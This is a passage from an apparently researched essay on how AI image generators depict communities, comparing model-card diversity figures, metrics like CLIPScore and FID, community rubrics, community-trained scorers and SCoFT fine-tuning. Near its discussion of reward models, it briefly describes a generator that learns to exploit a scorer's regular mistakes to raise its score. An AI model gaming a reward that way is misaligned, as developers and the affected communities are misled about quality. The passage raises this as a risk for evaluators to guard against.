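Google and OpenAI have both published counts of the people their models show when a request doesn't specify what kind of person to show. Google asked for 100 pictures of people in each of 140 professions. OpenAI used requests such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". In both cases, the newer model's pictures were more varied.

| Share of pictures | Earlier model | Later model |
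|---|---|---|
| Google: people with the lightest skin tones | 71% (Imagen 2) | 59% (Imagen 3) |
| Google: people perceived as feminine | 30% (Imagen 2) | 36% (Imagen 3) |
| OpenAI: single people classed as white | 90% (DALL·E 3) | 67% (GPT-4o) |
| OpenAI: single people classed as female | 14% (DALL·E 3) | 21% (GPT-4o) |

These changes are substantial, and no named community took part in them. But GPT-4o's generator is a different kind of model from DALL·E 3, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from deliberate correction. The averages also hide some losses. Among people pictured alone, the share that OpenAI's test classed as East Asian fell from 7 to 2 percent. Only another 2 percent were classed as Indian, although more than a third of the world's population lives in India and China. *Imagen 3* reports that the two darkest skin tones made up 0.3 percent of the pictures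 of people at work.

More importantly, the counts record who appears in the images but not how they are portrayed. For example, a test can count one more person as Middle Eastern without recording whether the image shows that person in front of a pyramid.

The companies' more recent documents contain less about depiction. In 2025 OpenAI promised to add more diverse examples in later training and named two measures of variety for tracking progress. It reports neither measure in its cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April 2026, or ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September. Instead, OpenAI measures how often requests designed to break its rules produce a forbidden picture that reaches the user. The rate was 1.64 percent for Images 2.0 and 1.09 and 1.41 percent for the two versions of Images 2.5, but the differences were not statistically significant. For hateful pictures, the rate was 0.36 percent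 for all three models. A stereotyped picture produced for the prompt "a person from Egypt" doesn't break these rules, so it would not be counted in these figures.

Google has done something similar. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) advertise "historically accurate scenes" and list safeguards such as data filtering, further training on human feedback and blocking. They include separate scores for editing doodles and rendering text, but none for which people the models depict or how they depict them. The companies may well run such tests privately, but without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether the progress of 2024 and 2025 has continued, and they have to rely on independent audits.

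None of these documents names an outside community. For Imagen 3, Google paid independent groups from universities, civil society and business to test the model using methods they chose. Google did not name the groups, and an internal council decided on the model's release. In Arnstein's terms, this was consultation. The two Gemini cards mention internal safety teams, specialist red-teamers and evaluators from outside the development team.

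### Who decides what counts as an error

Someone has to define a fault before it can be corrected centrally, and OpenAI's test for historical errors shows how hard that can be. The test uses requests for which, in the company's view, everyone in the picture should belong to the same group. DALL·E 3 scored 92 percent and GPT-4o scored 97 percent. One of the requests, "The founding fathers", is easy to mark, but another, "A stereotypical Indian person", is harder.

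The word "stereotypical" tends to produce a narrow answer, but India is diverse. Participants in the Indian focus groups complained that Stable Diffusion's pictures left out people from the north-east. A test that uses software to sort faces into "Indian", "East Asian" and "Southeast Asian" could easily put someone from Nagaland, a north-eastern state, in the wrong group. It would then count an accurate picture of an Indian as a mistake, and a developer who trained the model to score well on the test would make the erasure worse.

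A rule that works for some requests can also fail for others. Varying the people shown suits a request for a doctor but not one for a Viking. A ban on sexual pictures protects women from abuse, yet Stable Diffusion's filter blacked out pictures made from the prompt "a woman from Venezuela".

OpenAI's treatment of artists has a similar gap. After concerns from what it called the creative community, OpenAI made GPT-4o refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. Artists had demanded this for years, and the rule applied to every user from the first day. But it depends on an artist's name, so it would do little to protect Bangladeshi rickshaw painters, whose style is shared across their trade.

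OpenAI hopes to adapt pictures to the user's location, which would solve part of the problem. A user in Kenya who asked for a farmer would probably see a Kenyan farmer. This approach would not change what a teacher in Ohio gets for "a person from Egypt", because that request already names the country.

Defenders of central correction can reply that participation faces the same difficulty, because community members also disagree with each other. Blind Kenyans disagreed about rural pictures, and a model trained to satisfy one of the two dwarfism organisations could disappoint the other. A community with the final say might also be slower to correct a mistake, since reversing a hard-won agreement takes another round of meetings, while an engineer can withdraw a bad rule the same day.

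This reply is a good answer to anyone who expects participation to produce a single correct picture, but a weaker one to the claim that communities know things that developers don't. Reviewers at OpenAI or Google are unlikely to notice that a stepping stool is the kind people fall off. Complaints after release are a poor substitute for that knowledge, because companies respond most quickly to the loudest ones. Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people the week they went viral, but a badly drawn stool in a Kenyan classroom will probably never get that much attention.

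The two approaches can be combined. OpenAI already turns its testers' findings into automatic tests, and it could do the same with the objection to the stool. Someone would first have to turn one woman's judgement of a picture into something a computer can score. Every later model could then be tested with little extra effort and without another interview. The company would still decide whether to run the test and what to do if a model failed.

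## Whether a community's judgement can be stated and measured

Developers compare many versions of a model before they release one, and they cannot hold a workshop for each version. A community's idea of a good picture can influence that work only if someone turns it into a test that a computer can run. Some researchers have built such tests, while others doubt that a score can capture what people know about their own culture.

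### What the usual scores measure

Developers already use scores such as CLIPScore and Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). CLIPScore rates how well a picture matches a text. It uses CLIP, a model also used to filter training data, to turn the picture and the text into two lists of numbers, and bases the rating on the cosine similarity of the lists.

FID compares a collection of generated pictures with a collection of reference photographs. An older image-recognition network, Inception-v3, turns every picture into a list of numbers, and the distance is

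$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here μ is the average list for a collection, Σ describes how the numbers vary around that average, and r and g stand for the reference and generated pictures. Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A lower distance is better. If each picture had only one number, FID would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

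Both scores can penalise an accurate picture of an assistive device. A braille notetaker, for example, is an electronic device for writing notes and reading them by touch, typically without a screen. Suppose the single number measures how much of a picture a screen fills, from 0 to 10. The reference photographs of students taking notes mostly show laptops, so their average is 6, with a standard deviation of 1. Generator A draws every blind student with a laptop and matches both figures, so its FID is 0. Generator B draws notetakers correctly. Its average is 1, with the same deviation, so it scores much worse, with an FID of 25. Reference photographs of notetakers would reverse the result, so the choice of reference photographs determines which pictures count as good.

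CLIPScore has a similar weakness. The web probably contains far more labelled pictures of laptops than of braille notetakers, so CLIP may give a higher score to a device that looks like a laptop. Johnson, Hamna and colleagues point out in *To Make Text-to-Image Models that Work for Marginalized Communities* that researchers have rarely checked whether existing scores work for uncommon things that matter to marginalised groups.

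### Judges from inside and outside a region

Developers can ask people instead, but the answer depends on whom they ask. For *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) collected more than 65,000 judgements from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. Between 15 and 25 people in each region looked at photographs and generated pictures of six everyday things, including cooking pots, dogs and shopfronts. In one task, they chose the regions where they thought the object and the background could be found.

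People from outside a region tended to accept stereotypes as typical of it. They were more likely than residents to think that rural scenes and rudimentary buildings represented Africa and Southeast Asia, and that meat and potatoes represented Europe. Residents more often accepted ordinary pictures, such as a plain bag or a car on a street that could be almost anywhere. In a follow-up survey, a respondent in Europe explained that houses in the African pictures "were not developed", and a respondent in Southeast Asia expected European places to be "classy or elegant".

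The evidence for this pattern comes from example pictures and a small survey. In the overall counts for generated pictures, insiders and outsiders differed less consistently. The regions are also so large that a Nigerian would count as an insider for a picture of Kenya. Insiders sometimes disagreed even about photographs from their own region, for example about whether an object was a cooking pot.

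Hall and colleagues also tested CLIPScore, which reliably detected whether the requested object was in the picture. But when they used it to measure how well a picture matched the name of a region, generated pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia, which had the strongest stereotypes, could score two to five points higher than real photographs or generated pictures of Europe. A developer who trained a model to raise this score could therefore make its pictures more stereotyped.

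Hall and colleagues recommend comparing insiders' answers with outsiders' answers. If most outsiders call a picture typical of a place but most insiders do not, the picture probably shows a stereotype. A developer could measure that gap without asking anyone to define a stereotype, but would still need new judgements for new pictures.

### What happened when communities set the test

In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington let 21 participants write and edit their own prompts, as people do in everyday use. Editing did little to improve how the generator depicted disability. Participants also identified harms that earlier research had not discussed, involving race and class together with disability. Their prompts gave the researchers categories of terms that people with disabilities and health conditions use, which could make later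 automatic tests more realistic.

*Back to the communities* began as a plan to build a benchmark, a standard test that would score any image generator. The researchers collected aspects of culture from 27 earlier studies, such as food, clothing and festivals, and asked 34 people in three online workshops what was missing. Participants added items such as gait, hairstyles and tribal marks. But experts in cultural studies warned against a universal test, and other participants said that some pictures felt "kind of off" but could not explain why. The researchers dropped the benchmark and developed a method in which people from one culture rate pictures and then discuss them.

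They tried it with groups from eight countries. In each group, a member of the research team and two or three other people from the same culture rated pictures that Google's Gemini had made from 13 prompts, with three pictures per prompt. The raters saw stereotypes in nearly three-quarters of the 312 pictures and found about half of those demeaning. The Swiss group called every picture of Switzerland stereotypical but none demeaning, because the pictures matched the idealised image that the country uses to attract tourists. The Ugandan group found 60 percent of its pictures demeaning, and one member worried that they would put tourists off. Counting only stereotypes would therefore have made Switzerland's pictures look worse than Uganda's.

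The researchers measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for less agreement than that. Averaged over seven questions, it was 0.53 for the Pakistani group and 0.42 for the Irish group, but 0.01 for the South Korean group and −0.06 for the Nigerian group. These figures are rough because there were so few raters, but the Pakistani and Irish groups may have agreed more because each consisted of women in the same age range. Recruiting people who are alike can also produce agreement, which developers often treat as a sign of good data.

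Some of the disagreements came from differences in knowledge. The generator dressed a Swiss person in Bavarian lederhosen, which are German. On a five-point scale for coherence, the two French-speaking Swiss raters gave the picture 5 and 4, and the only German-speaking rater, who knew the clothes weren't Swiss, gave it 1. The average was 3.3, although the best-informed rater gave the lowest score. Other disagreements were about what people found acceptable. Two Nigerian men gave a picture of a Nigerian person 4 and 5 for satisfaction. The only woman in the group, who was also the only one still living in Nigeria, gave it 2 and called it demeaning.

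### Thin and thick evaluation

Some researchers conclude that scores are the wrong tool for much of this work. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues at Google (2025) borrow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between thin and thick description. A thin description of a wink records that someone closed one eye, while a thick one explains what the wink meant to the people involved. The researchers argue that developers use thin tests for questions that need thick ones.

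They worked with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Participants suggested prompts, judged the resulting pictures alone, and then discussed them in workshops lasting about four hours. The researchers grouped the participants' comments under five headings:

- Incorrectness means that the picture gets a physical thing wrong. The generator could not draw the Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure.
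- Missingness means that something expected is absent. One Sri Lankan noticed that the pictures never showed a beach, although the country is an island.
- Specificity concerns whether details belong to the right group, such as a sari from the right part of India.
- Coherence concerns whether the parts of a picture belong together. A Pakistani participant objected to women wearing jewellery at the Press Club, where women go to protest.
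- Connotation is what a picture suggests. For one Pakistani man, a beard on every face recalled a Western stereotype.

A computer could compare a generated image of the Lotus Tower with a photograph. The jewellery is harder to test, because a program would need information about what women do at the Press Club, and participants often could not put such knowledge into words and said things like "there's a vibe" instead.

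People also disagreed about what they wanted. In the Pakistani workshop, one person thought that pictures of women in traditional clothes made the country look backward, and another answered that most women did dress that way. The first then suggested that one picture in four could show a woman in modern dress. This compromise concerns the mix of pictures in a set, which no score for a single picture can express, so a developer would have to test several pictures together.

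The discussions also changed what participants noticed. A Sri Lankan participant said that after talking about a picture with others, everyone would have "a more keen eye" for the next one. This is an improvement, but it means that ratings from before and after a discussion may not measure the same thing.

Qadri and colleagues accept that their method takes time and is hard to scale. They want thick evaluation to complement thin tests instead of replacing them, and they leave open how developers should use the results. That is a serious gap, because an engineer can't tell from a transcript of a four-hour conversation which of two models to release.

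### Turning judgements into a checklist

A checklist is one way to bridge that gap. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) made checklists, or rubrics, for six objects. They held hour-long online workshops with ten blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from neighbouring Kerala. Participants looked at photographs and generated pictures, explained which were fit to show the public, and listed what mattered most.

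The researchers turned the answers into yes-or-no criteria. A guide cane, which a blind person holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles, has to look like a stick about five feet long, with white sections and a tip at the bottom. It cannot be a wooden walking stick or have a crooked handle or candy-cane stripes. A picture passes only if it meets every criterion.

The rubrics include preferences as well as facts. Braille notetakers can have either a standard keyboard or a braille one, but blind participants consistently preferred pictures with the braille keyboard, because it emphasised touch and supported their campaign for investment in accessible technology. An engineer could not have worked out this preference from knowledge of the device alone.

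For comparison, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write its own criteria. Its list for a Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, overlapped substantially with the community's. Its list for a braille notetaker required "a display for visual feedback", which a blind person cannot use. A developer who relied on that list would have misjudged both accurate and inaccurate pictures.

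A member of the research team then applied the community rubrics to 50 generated pictures of each object, and the researchers had GPT-4o apply the same rubrics.

| Object | Passed by the researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if GPT-4o had failed every picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
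| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

The agreement rates of 78 to 88 percent are misleading because most pictures were wrong. The last column, derived from the researchers' figures, shows that an automatic judge that failed every picture would have agreed with the researcher at least as often as GPT-4o did for every object except the cane. GPT-4o's errors also matter in practice. It passed about ten of the 50 notetaker pictures, and about three-quarters of those were wrong.

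The automatic judge, GPT-4o, did best on simple visible features. It agreed with the researcher 98 percent of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39 percent of the time on whether braille dots formed a valid pattern, which is below the 50 percent expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Many of the details it judged badly were very important to participants.

Even so, a checklist records the reasons for a judgement, which gives engineers something specific to fix. The researchers learned from theirs that most of the generators had left out the drum's black circular membrane, and that pictures from GPT-Image-1 failed mainly because of decorative patterns that real drums don't usually have.

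Johnson and colleagues kept the rubrics simple by leaving out whatever participants strongly disagreed about, such as whether a cane with red reflective tape was a good example. They acknowledge that this could reproduce the dominant view. Disagreement was common even about single objects, and participants' verdicts differed on a third of the workshop pictures. The rubrics matched the majority's verdict on more than 80 percent of those pictures, but this was an easy test because the researchers had built the rubrics from the same discussions. They haven't tried rubrics on whole scenes, such as a classroom where a girl gives a presentation from an unsafe stool.

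### Learning from a community's ratings

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* describes training an automatic scorer on one community's ratings instead of writing rules. The researchers built a scorer for each of the three disability organisations that had made picture libraries with Microsoft.

The data were ratings from 1 to 5, and each organisation's lead was asked for roughly 300 of them. The researchers had first asked leads which of two pictures was better, but the leads found this difficult when, for example, one picture made an adult with a disability look like a child and the other left the disability out. The two were equally bad, so a forced choice would have recorded a preference the lead did not have.

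The scorer is a version of Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small Microsoft model that takes pictures and text as input. It receives a description of the community, the generated picture and the prompt, and it outputs a number from 1 to 5. The researchers fine-tuned it on 70 percent of a lead's ratings and used the rest to choose the best version. The training aims to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\phi(r\mid x,t)\right]$$

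where x is the picture, t is the prompt, r is the lead's rating, φ is the model's adjustable numbers, and P is the probability that the model gives to that rating. If it gives the lead's rating a probability of 0.8, the penalty is 0.22, and if it gives 0.1, the penalty is 2.30. Training took between two and three and a half hours on one graphics processor, so computing power would not prevent an organisation from having its own scorer.

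To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking", and asked the same leads to rate 90 to 120 new pictures. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares the order in which the lead and the scorer put pairs of pictures. If C pairs are in the same order and D pairs are in the opposite order, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

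A τ of 1 means that the orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Method | Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa | Short Stature Society of Kenya | Little People of America |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2, trained on many people's general preferences | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| CAIRE, designed to measure cultural relevance | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LLaVAScore, a model's rating of how well picture and text match | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
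| Phi-4 without the community's ratings | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

CLIPScore was almost useless for predicting what the leads thought. It also conflicted with people's rankings in SCoFT, a project that trained a generator on pictures chosen by community members. The community scorers did best for all three organisations, and their gain over the same model without the few hundred ratings was large and statistically significant.

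The scorers were still far from reliable. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.50 means the scorer and the lead put about 75 percent of pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.22 means about 61 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Their advantage over LLaVAScore, the best ready-made alternative, was not statistically significant for any of the organisations after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

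The result was weakest for the blind trust. The researchers also used quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It counts a two-point miss four times as heavily as a one-point miss. The blind trust's scorer reached 0.24. When the trust's lead rated some pictures again six months later, his agreement with his own earlier ratings was 0.54. No scorer could be expected to match one set of his ratings perfectly, but this one still had plenty of room to improve. The researchers say that a scorer was unreliable for a community that had not supplied all its ratings.

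The test was fairly easy in some respects. The new prompts deliberately covered subjects from the libraries, so the results don't show how a scorer would handle an unfamiliar subject. The researchers had removed the most offensive pictures before the leads saw them, and they warn that the scorers may not detect extreme harms. The scorers also judge one picture at a time, so a generator that drew the same approved shopkeeper for every request for a shopkeeper could score well.

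The researchers used the scorers to filter finished pictures, keeping those with a predicted rating of 4 or 5, and not to alter a generator. Phi-4 without the ratings kept 95 to 100 percent of all pictures. The community scorers kept 20 to 50 percent of the pictures that the leads considered bad and 69 to 90 percent of those they considered good. Filtering with the community scorers would noticeably improve what users see, but would also discard some good pictures. Because a filter can only choose among the pictures it gets, it cannot supply a safe stool if every picture shows a dangerous one.

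### What an average hides

Each scorer learned from one lead, so its training data did not include disagreement among members. Using more raters would not capture that disagreement if the developer then averaged their ratings. In this invented example, two groups of Pakistanis rate three pictures of a Pakistani woman. Group A likes to see traditional dress, and group B thinks it makes the country look backward.

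| Picture | Group A | Group B | Average if the groups are equal | Average if A has 80% of the raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional dress | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| A dull portrait | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A portrait both groups like | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With equal groups, the picture that divides people gets the same score as one nobody cares about. A large share of neutral ratings also complicated a Montreal project that trained a generator on residents' preferences. When most raters belong to group A, the traditional picture ranks first, ahead of one that everybody considers good, even though a fifth of the raters gave the traditional picture the lowest rating. Hall and colleagues warn against majority votes because they can hide how strongly people disagree and why the minority holds its view.

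A developer could instead use the lowest group average, which would be 1, 3 and 4 for the three pictures. This protects group B, but somebody has to know beforehand which groups matter. If the developer had sorted the Swiss raters by age instead of language, the problem with the lederhosen might have stayed hidden. Each group would also need enough ratings, and the scorers needed about 300 each. Only the dull portraits may be left if every group can veto a picture.

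A score also goes out of date. An Indian participant told Qadri and colleagues that Punjabi women used to cover their heads, but that she no longer saw anyone doing so, even in villages. A scorer trained on her mother's ratings might have given higher scores to images of women in headscarves. A developer could collect new ratings every year or two, but would have to pay for them each time.

### Why developers still need a number

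Despite these problems, a community's judgement has to be turned into data to affect training, because training adjusts a model's numbers to reduce an error or raise a reward. Without community scores, developers would still use CLIPScore, FID and predictions of beauty, which also contain opinions about what a good picture is, but other people's. A community scorer with a τ of 0.35 is a poor substitute for the Short Stature Society's lead, but it is much better than CLIPScore, which has a τ of 0.02.

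The choice of test can depend on the question. A checklist suits objects such as a cane or a drum, if a person checks the details that software gets wrong. For whole scenes, a checklist would be too long, but a scorer can sort large numbers of pictures. People still need to discuss what a picture suggests, or how many women in a set should wear traditional dress, though the outcome can be a number, such as one picture in four.

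Training is the most demanding use of a score. *Measuring Preferred Representation* suggests that scorers could serve as reward models, whose scores steer a generator's training. An occasional mistake by a scorer used as a filter lets through one bad picture, but a generator in training can learn to exploit a mistake that the scorer makes regularly. GPT-4o passed 17 percent of the pictures of Kerala's racing boats, although none of them met the community's criteria. A generator trained on GPT-4o's scores could learn to draw the kinds of wrong boat that GPT-4o passes, and its score would rise as it did so. To notice this, the developer would have to keep showing new pictures to people who know the boats.

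## What happens when a model is trained on pictures chosen by community members

Members of a community can supply good pictures for a generator to learn from, instead of scoring the ones it produces. In *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) tested this for five countries and asked people who knew those countries to rank the results. They started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is several generations old, so their results are weak evidence of how current products depict people. The experiment is still the clearest test of whether a few community-chosen pictures can change what a generator produces.

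### The pictures

Liu and colleagues recruited at least five people for each of five countries (China, Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria), all of whom had lived in that country for at least five years. Each person supplied and captioned 20 to 30 pictures. The researchers describe the collection, the Cross-Cultural Understanding Benchmark (CCUB), as having 150 to 200 pictures per country, though their detailed count ranges from 134 for Mexico to 189 for China.

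The researchers divided the subjects into nine categories, such as food, clothing, architecture and festivals, and wanted both traditional and modern examples. Contributors submitted their own photographs or links to pictures they found through Google. The linked pictures were already on the web, where any company could have collected them, so the contributors' role was to choose and caption them.

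### How the training works

Retraining all of a large model's numbers takes a lot of memory, and on so few pictures it can easily go wrong. Liu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original numbers and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the tables of numbers in the network, the adapted table is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which makes a million numbers. The researchers used a rank of 64, so B would have 1,000 × 64 numbers and A would have 64 × 1,000. Training would then adjust 128,000 numbers instead of a million. The whole process took about two and a half hours per country on one graphics processor.

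SCoFT, short for self-contrastive fine-tuning, trains the model on the community's pictures with the usual goal of estimating the noise added to them. It adds three penalties to that goal.

The first penalty discourages memorising. A model that trains for a long time on 150 pictures may start to copy them. For example, one caption in the collection describes women in Korean hanbok walking down a street, and the model could learn to reproduce that exact photograph when given the caption. To prevent this, a captioning program writes plainer descriptions of the same picture, perhaps "two women walking on a street". The penalty grows as the model's noise estimate for the contributor's caption moves away from its estimate for the plainer ones.

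When the researchers added this penalty to ordinary fine-tuning, the average similarity between new pictures and the training pictures with the same captions fell from 0.591 to 0.550, and variety among the new pictures rose from 0.302 to 0.356. These improvements are modest, and the penalty may have a drawback. It makes the model respond to a contributor's precise words more as it would to generic ones, but the precise words are part of what the contributor knows.

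The second penalty, called perceptual loss, compares pictures instead of noise. The program adds noise to a contributor's picture, lets the model clean it up in 20 steps, and uses part of CLIP to compare the result with the original. CLIP responds more to objects than to exact colours, so a model that draws the right kind of roof in a different light gets only a small penalty. However, CLIP learned from web data, so pictures from outside the community still influence which differences count.

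The third penalty treats the original model's own pictures as examples to avoid. For each community picture, unaltered Stable Diffusion draws five alternatives from a plain caption with a phrase such as "in Korea" added. A tool called ControlNet makes them follow the layout of the community's picture, so that they differ mainly in cultural detail. A filter removes any that look too much like the community's picture. The penalty is a triplet loss, which compares three pictures at a time:

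$$\mathcal{L}_C=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(S(\hat{x},x^+)-\lambda S(\hat{x},x^-)+m,\ 0\right)\right]$$

Here x̂ is the new model's picture, x⁺ the community's and x⁻ the old model's. The number λ sets how much the old picture counts, and m is a safety margin. Liu and colleagues call S a similarity function, but the formula works as they intend only if S is a distance, which is higher for pictures that differ more.

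Suppose λ is 1 and m is 0.2. Early in training, the new picture is at a distance of 0.6 from the community's picture and 0.3 from the old model's. The penalty is 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so training pushes the model to change. Later, the distances are 0.3 and 0.7. The sum is now −0.2, which the formula replaces with 0, so training no longer pushes the model to change.

Nobody from the five countries judged the examples that the model was trained to avoid. The method assumes that the old model's picture is worse than the contributor's, which would be wrong for subjects that the old model already drew well.

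### What people preferred

In the test, 51 people made 766 comparisons of pictures for the country they knew. Like the contributors, they had at least five years' experience of its culture. Each survey page showed one prompt and four pictures, one from unaltered Stable Diffusion and three from versions that added the penalties one at a time. People ranked the pictures from 1 (best) to 4 on each question.

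| Version | Fits the description | Represents the culture | Least stereotypical | Least offensive | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered Stable Diffusion | 3.09 | 3.07 | 2.98 | 3.07 | 0.813 |
| Trained on CCUB with the memorising penalty | 2.57 | 2.56 | 2.66 | 2.59 | 0.802 |
| Perceptual loss added | 2.33 | 2.35 | 2.34 | 2.30 | 0.800 |
| Contrastive penalty added | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.78 | 0.799 |

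The full method clearly won on every question, which is a change at level 4 of the six-level scale. People thought its pictures fitted their descriptions best, but the same pictures scored lowest on CLIPScore, an automatic rating of how well a picture matches its text. A developer who relied on CLIPScore would have rejected the version that people preferred.

An average rank of 1.78 shows that people usually found the full method's picture less offensive than the other three, but because ranks are relative, all four pictures could still have been offensive.

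The researchers also compared the versions in pairs. People found the first trained version less offensive than unaltered Stable Diffusion 63 percent of the time. Adding perceptual loss improved on that version 56 percent of the time, and adding the contrastive penalty improved on the result 62 percent of the time. Only the first step added pictures from the community, but the contrastive penalty helped almost as often, so much of the total gain depended on how engineers used the pictures.

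India was a partial exception. Under one statistical method for combining the rankings, the version without the contrastive penalty came first there, while the full method came first in the other four countries. Under a second statistical method, the full method came first in India too, so the exception may not mean much. Liu and colleagues also warn that the first statistical method is designed to find a single consensus and can undervalue a small group with an unusual but well-informed view.

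The benefit may have varied by country in other ways. The researchers used a metric related to Fréchet Inception Distance to measure how far each model's pictures were from a separate set of CCUB pictures. With the full method, the distance fell from 40.0 to 18.3 for India, but only from 25.8 to 24.4 for Mexico.

### Whether the community's choice made the difference

The survey compared the trained versions with an unaltered model, and they differed in several ways. The trained versions had extra training on pictures of the country. These pictures came from a small, tidy collection with handwritten captions, and the researchers had made sure that it included modern life. The people who chose the pictures also knew the country well, and only this last difference depends on participation.

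Liu and colleagues noticed that their models tended to make scenes look more modern, and believed this reduced stereotypes. The request for modern pictures could explain much of this shift, and an outsider given the same instructions might have produced a similar one.

A proper control would use the same number of pictures chosen by outsiders. For Korea, people with no connection to the country would choose 162 pictures under the same nine headings and write captions of about the same length. The researchers would train a second model on these in the same way, and Koreans would compare the two models' pictures without knowing which model made which. If they preferred those from the community's model, the difference would be due to the community's choice of pictures or its captions. If they had no preference, careful selection by anyone would probably be enough.

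The researchers could also have outsiders caption the community's pictures and community members caption the outsiders' pictures. That would show whether the useful knowledge was in the pictures or the captions.

Such a trial would need many raters. If people really preferred the community's version 55 percent of the time, the researchers would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference. Judgements by the same person are not fully independent, so the actual number would be higher. Each extra model would take only a few hours to train.

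Outsiders would probably do worse at choosing pictures of some subjects. *The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) describes World Wide Dishes, a collection of 765 dishes that volunteers from many countries submitted. The researchers could not find 462 of them in a collection of 2,414 dishes drawn from Wikipedia and its sister sites. That web collection had ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for pottage, which it linked to many countries and illustrated with a potato dish with truffle. Nigerian volunteers had submitted three different pottages, adalu, úkwà and akìdì. An outsider gathering pictures of Nigerian food could easily use the picture of the truffle dish instead of one of these.

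But outsiders can also improve a model a good deal. In *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on either real photographs of activities in each country or pictures made by newer commercial generators. They then applied 70 percent of the resulting change to the original model, because larger changes exaggerated cultural details. People from ten countries compared the two kinds of model on 274 prompts and favoured the kind trained on AI-made pictures in 62.1 percent of their judgements.

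This is the closest thing to the missing control, but a community chose neither set of pictures. The researchers warn that photographs collected automatically from the web can include irrelevant ones, so a community's own selection might have done better. The result still shows that real photographs are not always the best training material, even when the judges are people from the country.

Malakouti and colleagues also included a control that SCoFT lacked, in which they changed the model's weights at random by a similar amount. The model's score for cultural faithfulness hardly changed, going from 3.75 to 3.77 out of 5. Training on photographs raised it to 4.13, and training on AI-made pictures to 4.46. GPT-4o gave these scores, so they are weaker evidence than the human judgements.

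Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers tested activities they had left out of the training. The unaltered model scored 3.69, compared with 3.68 after training on photographs and 3.82 after training on AI-made pictures. A community that supplies pictures of weddings may therefore get better pictures of weddings but see little change in pictures of hospitals. Liu and colleagues show good pictures of bedrooms and classrooms, which were outside their nine categories, but did not measure how well their method worked on such subjects.

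Malakouti and colleagues improved pictures of countries for which they used no training pictures. They combined the changes learned for similar countries, judging similarity from descriptions written by language models. People from 11 countries gave the result an average rank of 1.72, where lower is better, compared with 2.08 for the unaltered model. Since a model can improve this much without anyone from the country choosing a picture, outperforming an unaltered model is weak evidence that participation helped.

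### Newer models

Later projects have trained newer generators on pictures that artists or communities supplied, but their measurements are weaker than SCoFT's. *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) describes nine workshops, attended by more than 200 people and run by Gooey.AI, a technology company, and Goethe-Institut India, a cultural organisation. Participants assembled their own sets of pictures and used them to adapt Flux, a newer generator than Stable Diffusion 1.4, with LoRA.

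They had found that ordinary generators turned requests for Mughal miniatures, a style of Indian court painting, into generic palace scenes. With the adapted models, they made miniatures of women riding bicycles and protesting in New Delhi. Participants ran the tools more than 1,600 times. Prasad and colleagues give examples and participants' reflections, but no ratings from before and after the training. The examples suggest that the method works with newer models, but they don't show how often it works or how much it improves the pictures.

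Simanjuntak, Sianipar and colleagues (*Multimodal Conditioning of Fine-Tuned Stable Diffusion XL*, 2026) adapted Stable Diffusion XL with 125 pictures of patterns from Ulos, the ceremonial cloth of the Batak people of North Sumatra. Nearly all the pictures they started with came from a digital weaving platform, and only six came from weavers and a museum. The researchers wrote the captions themselves.

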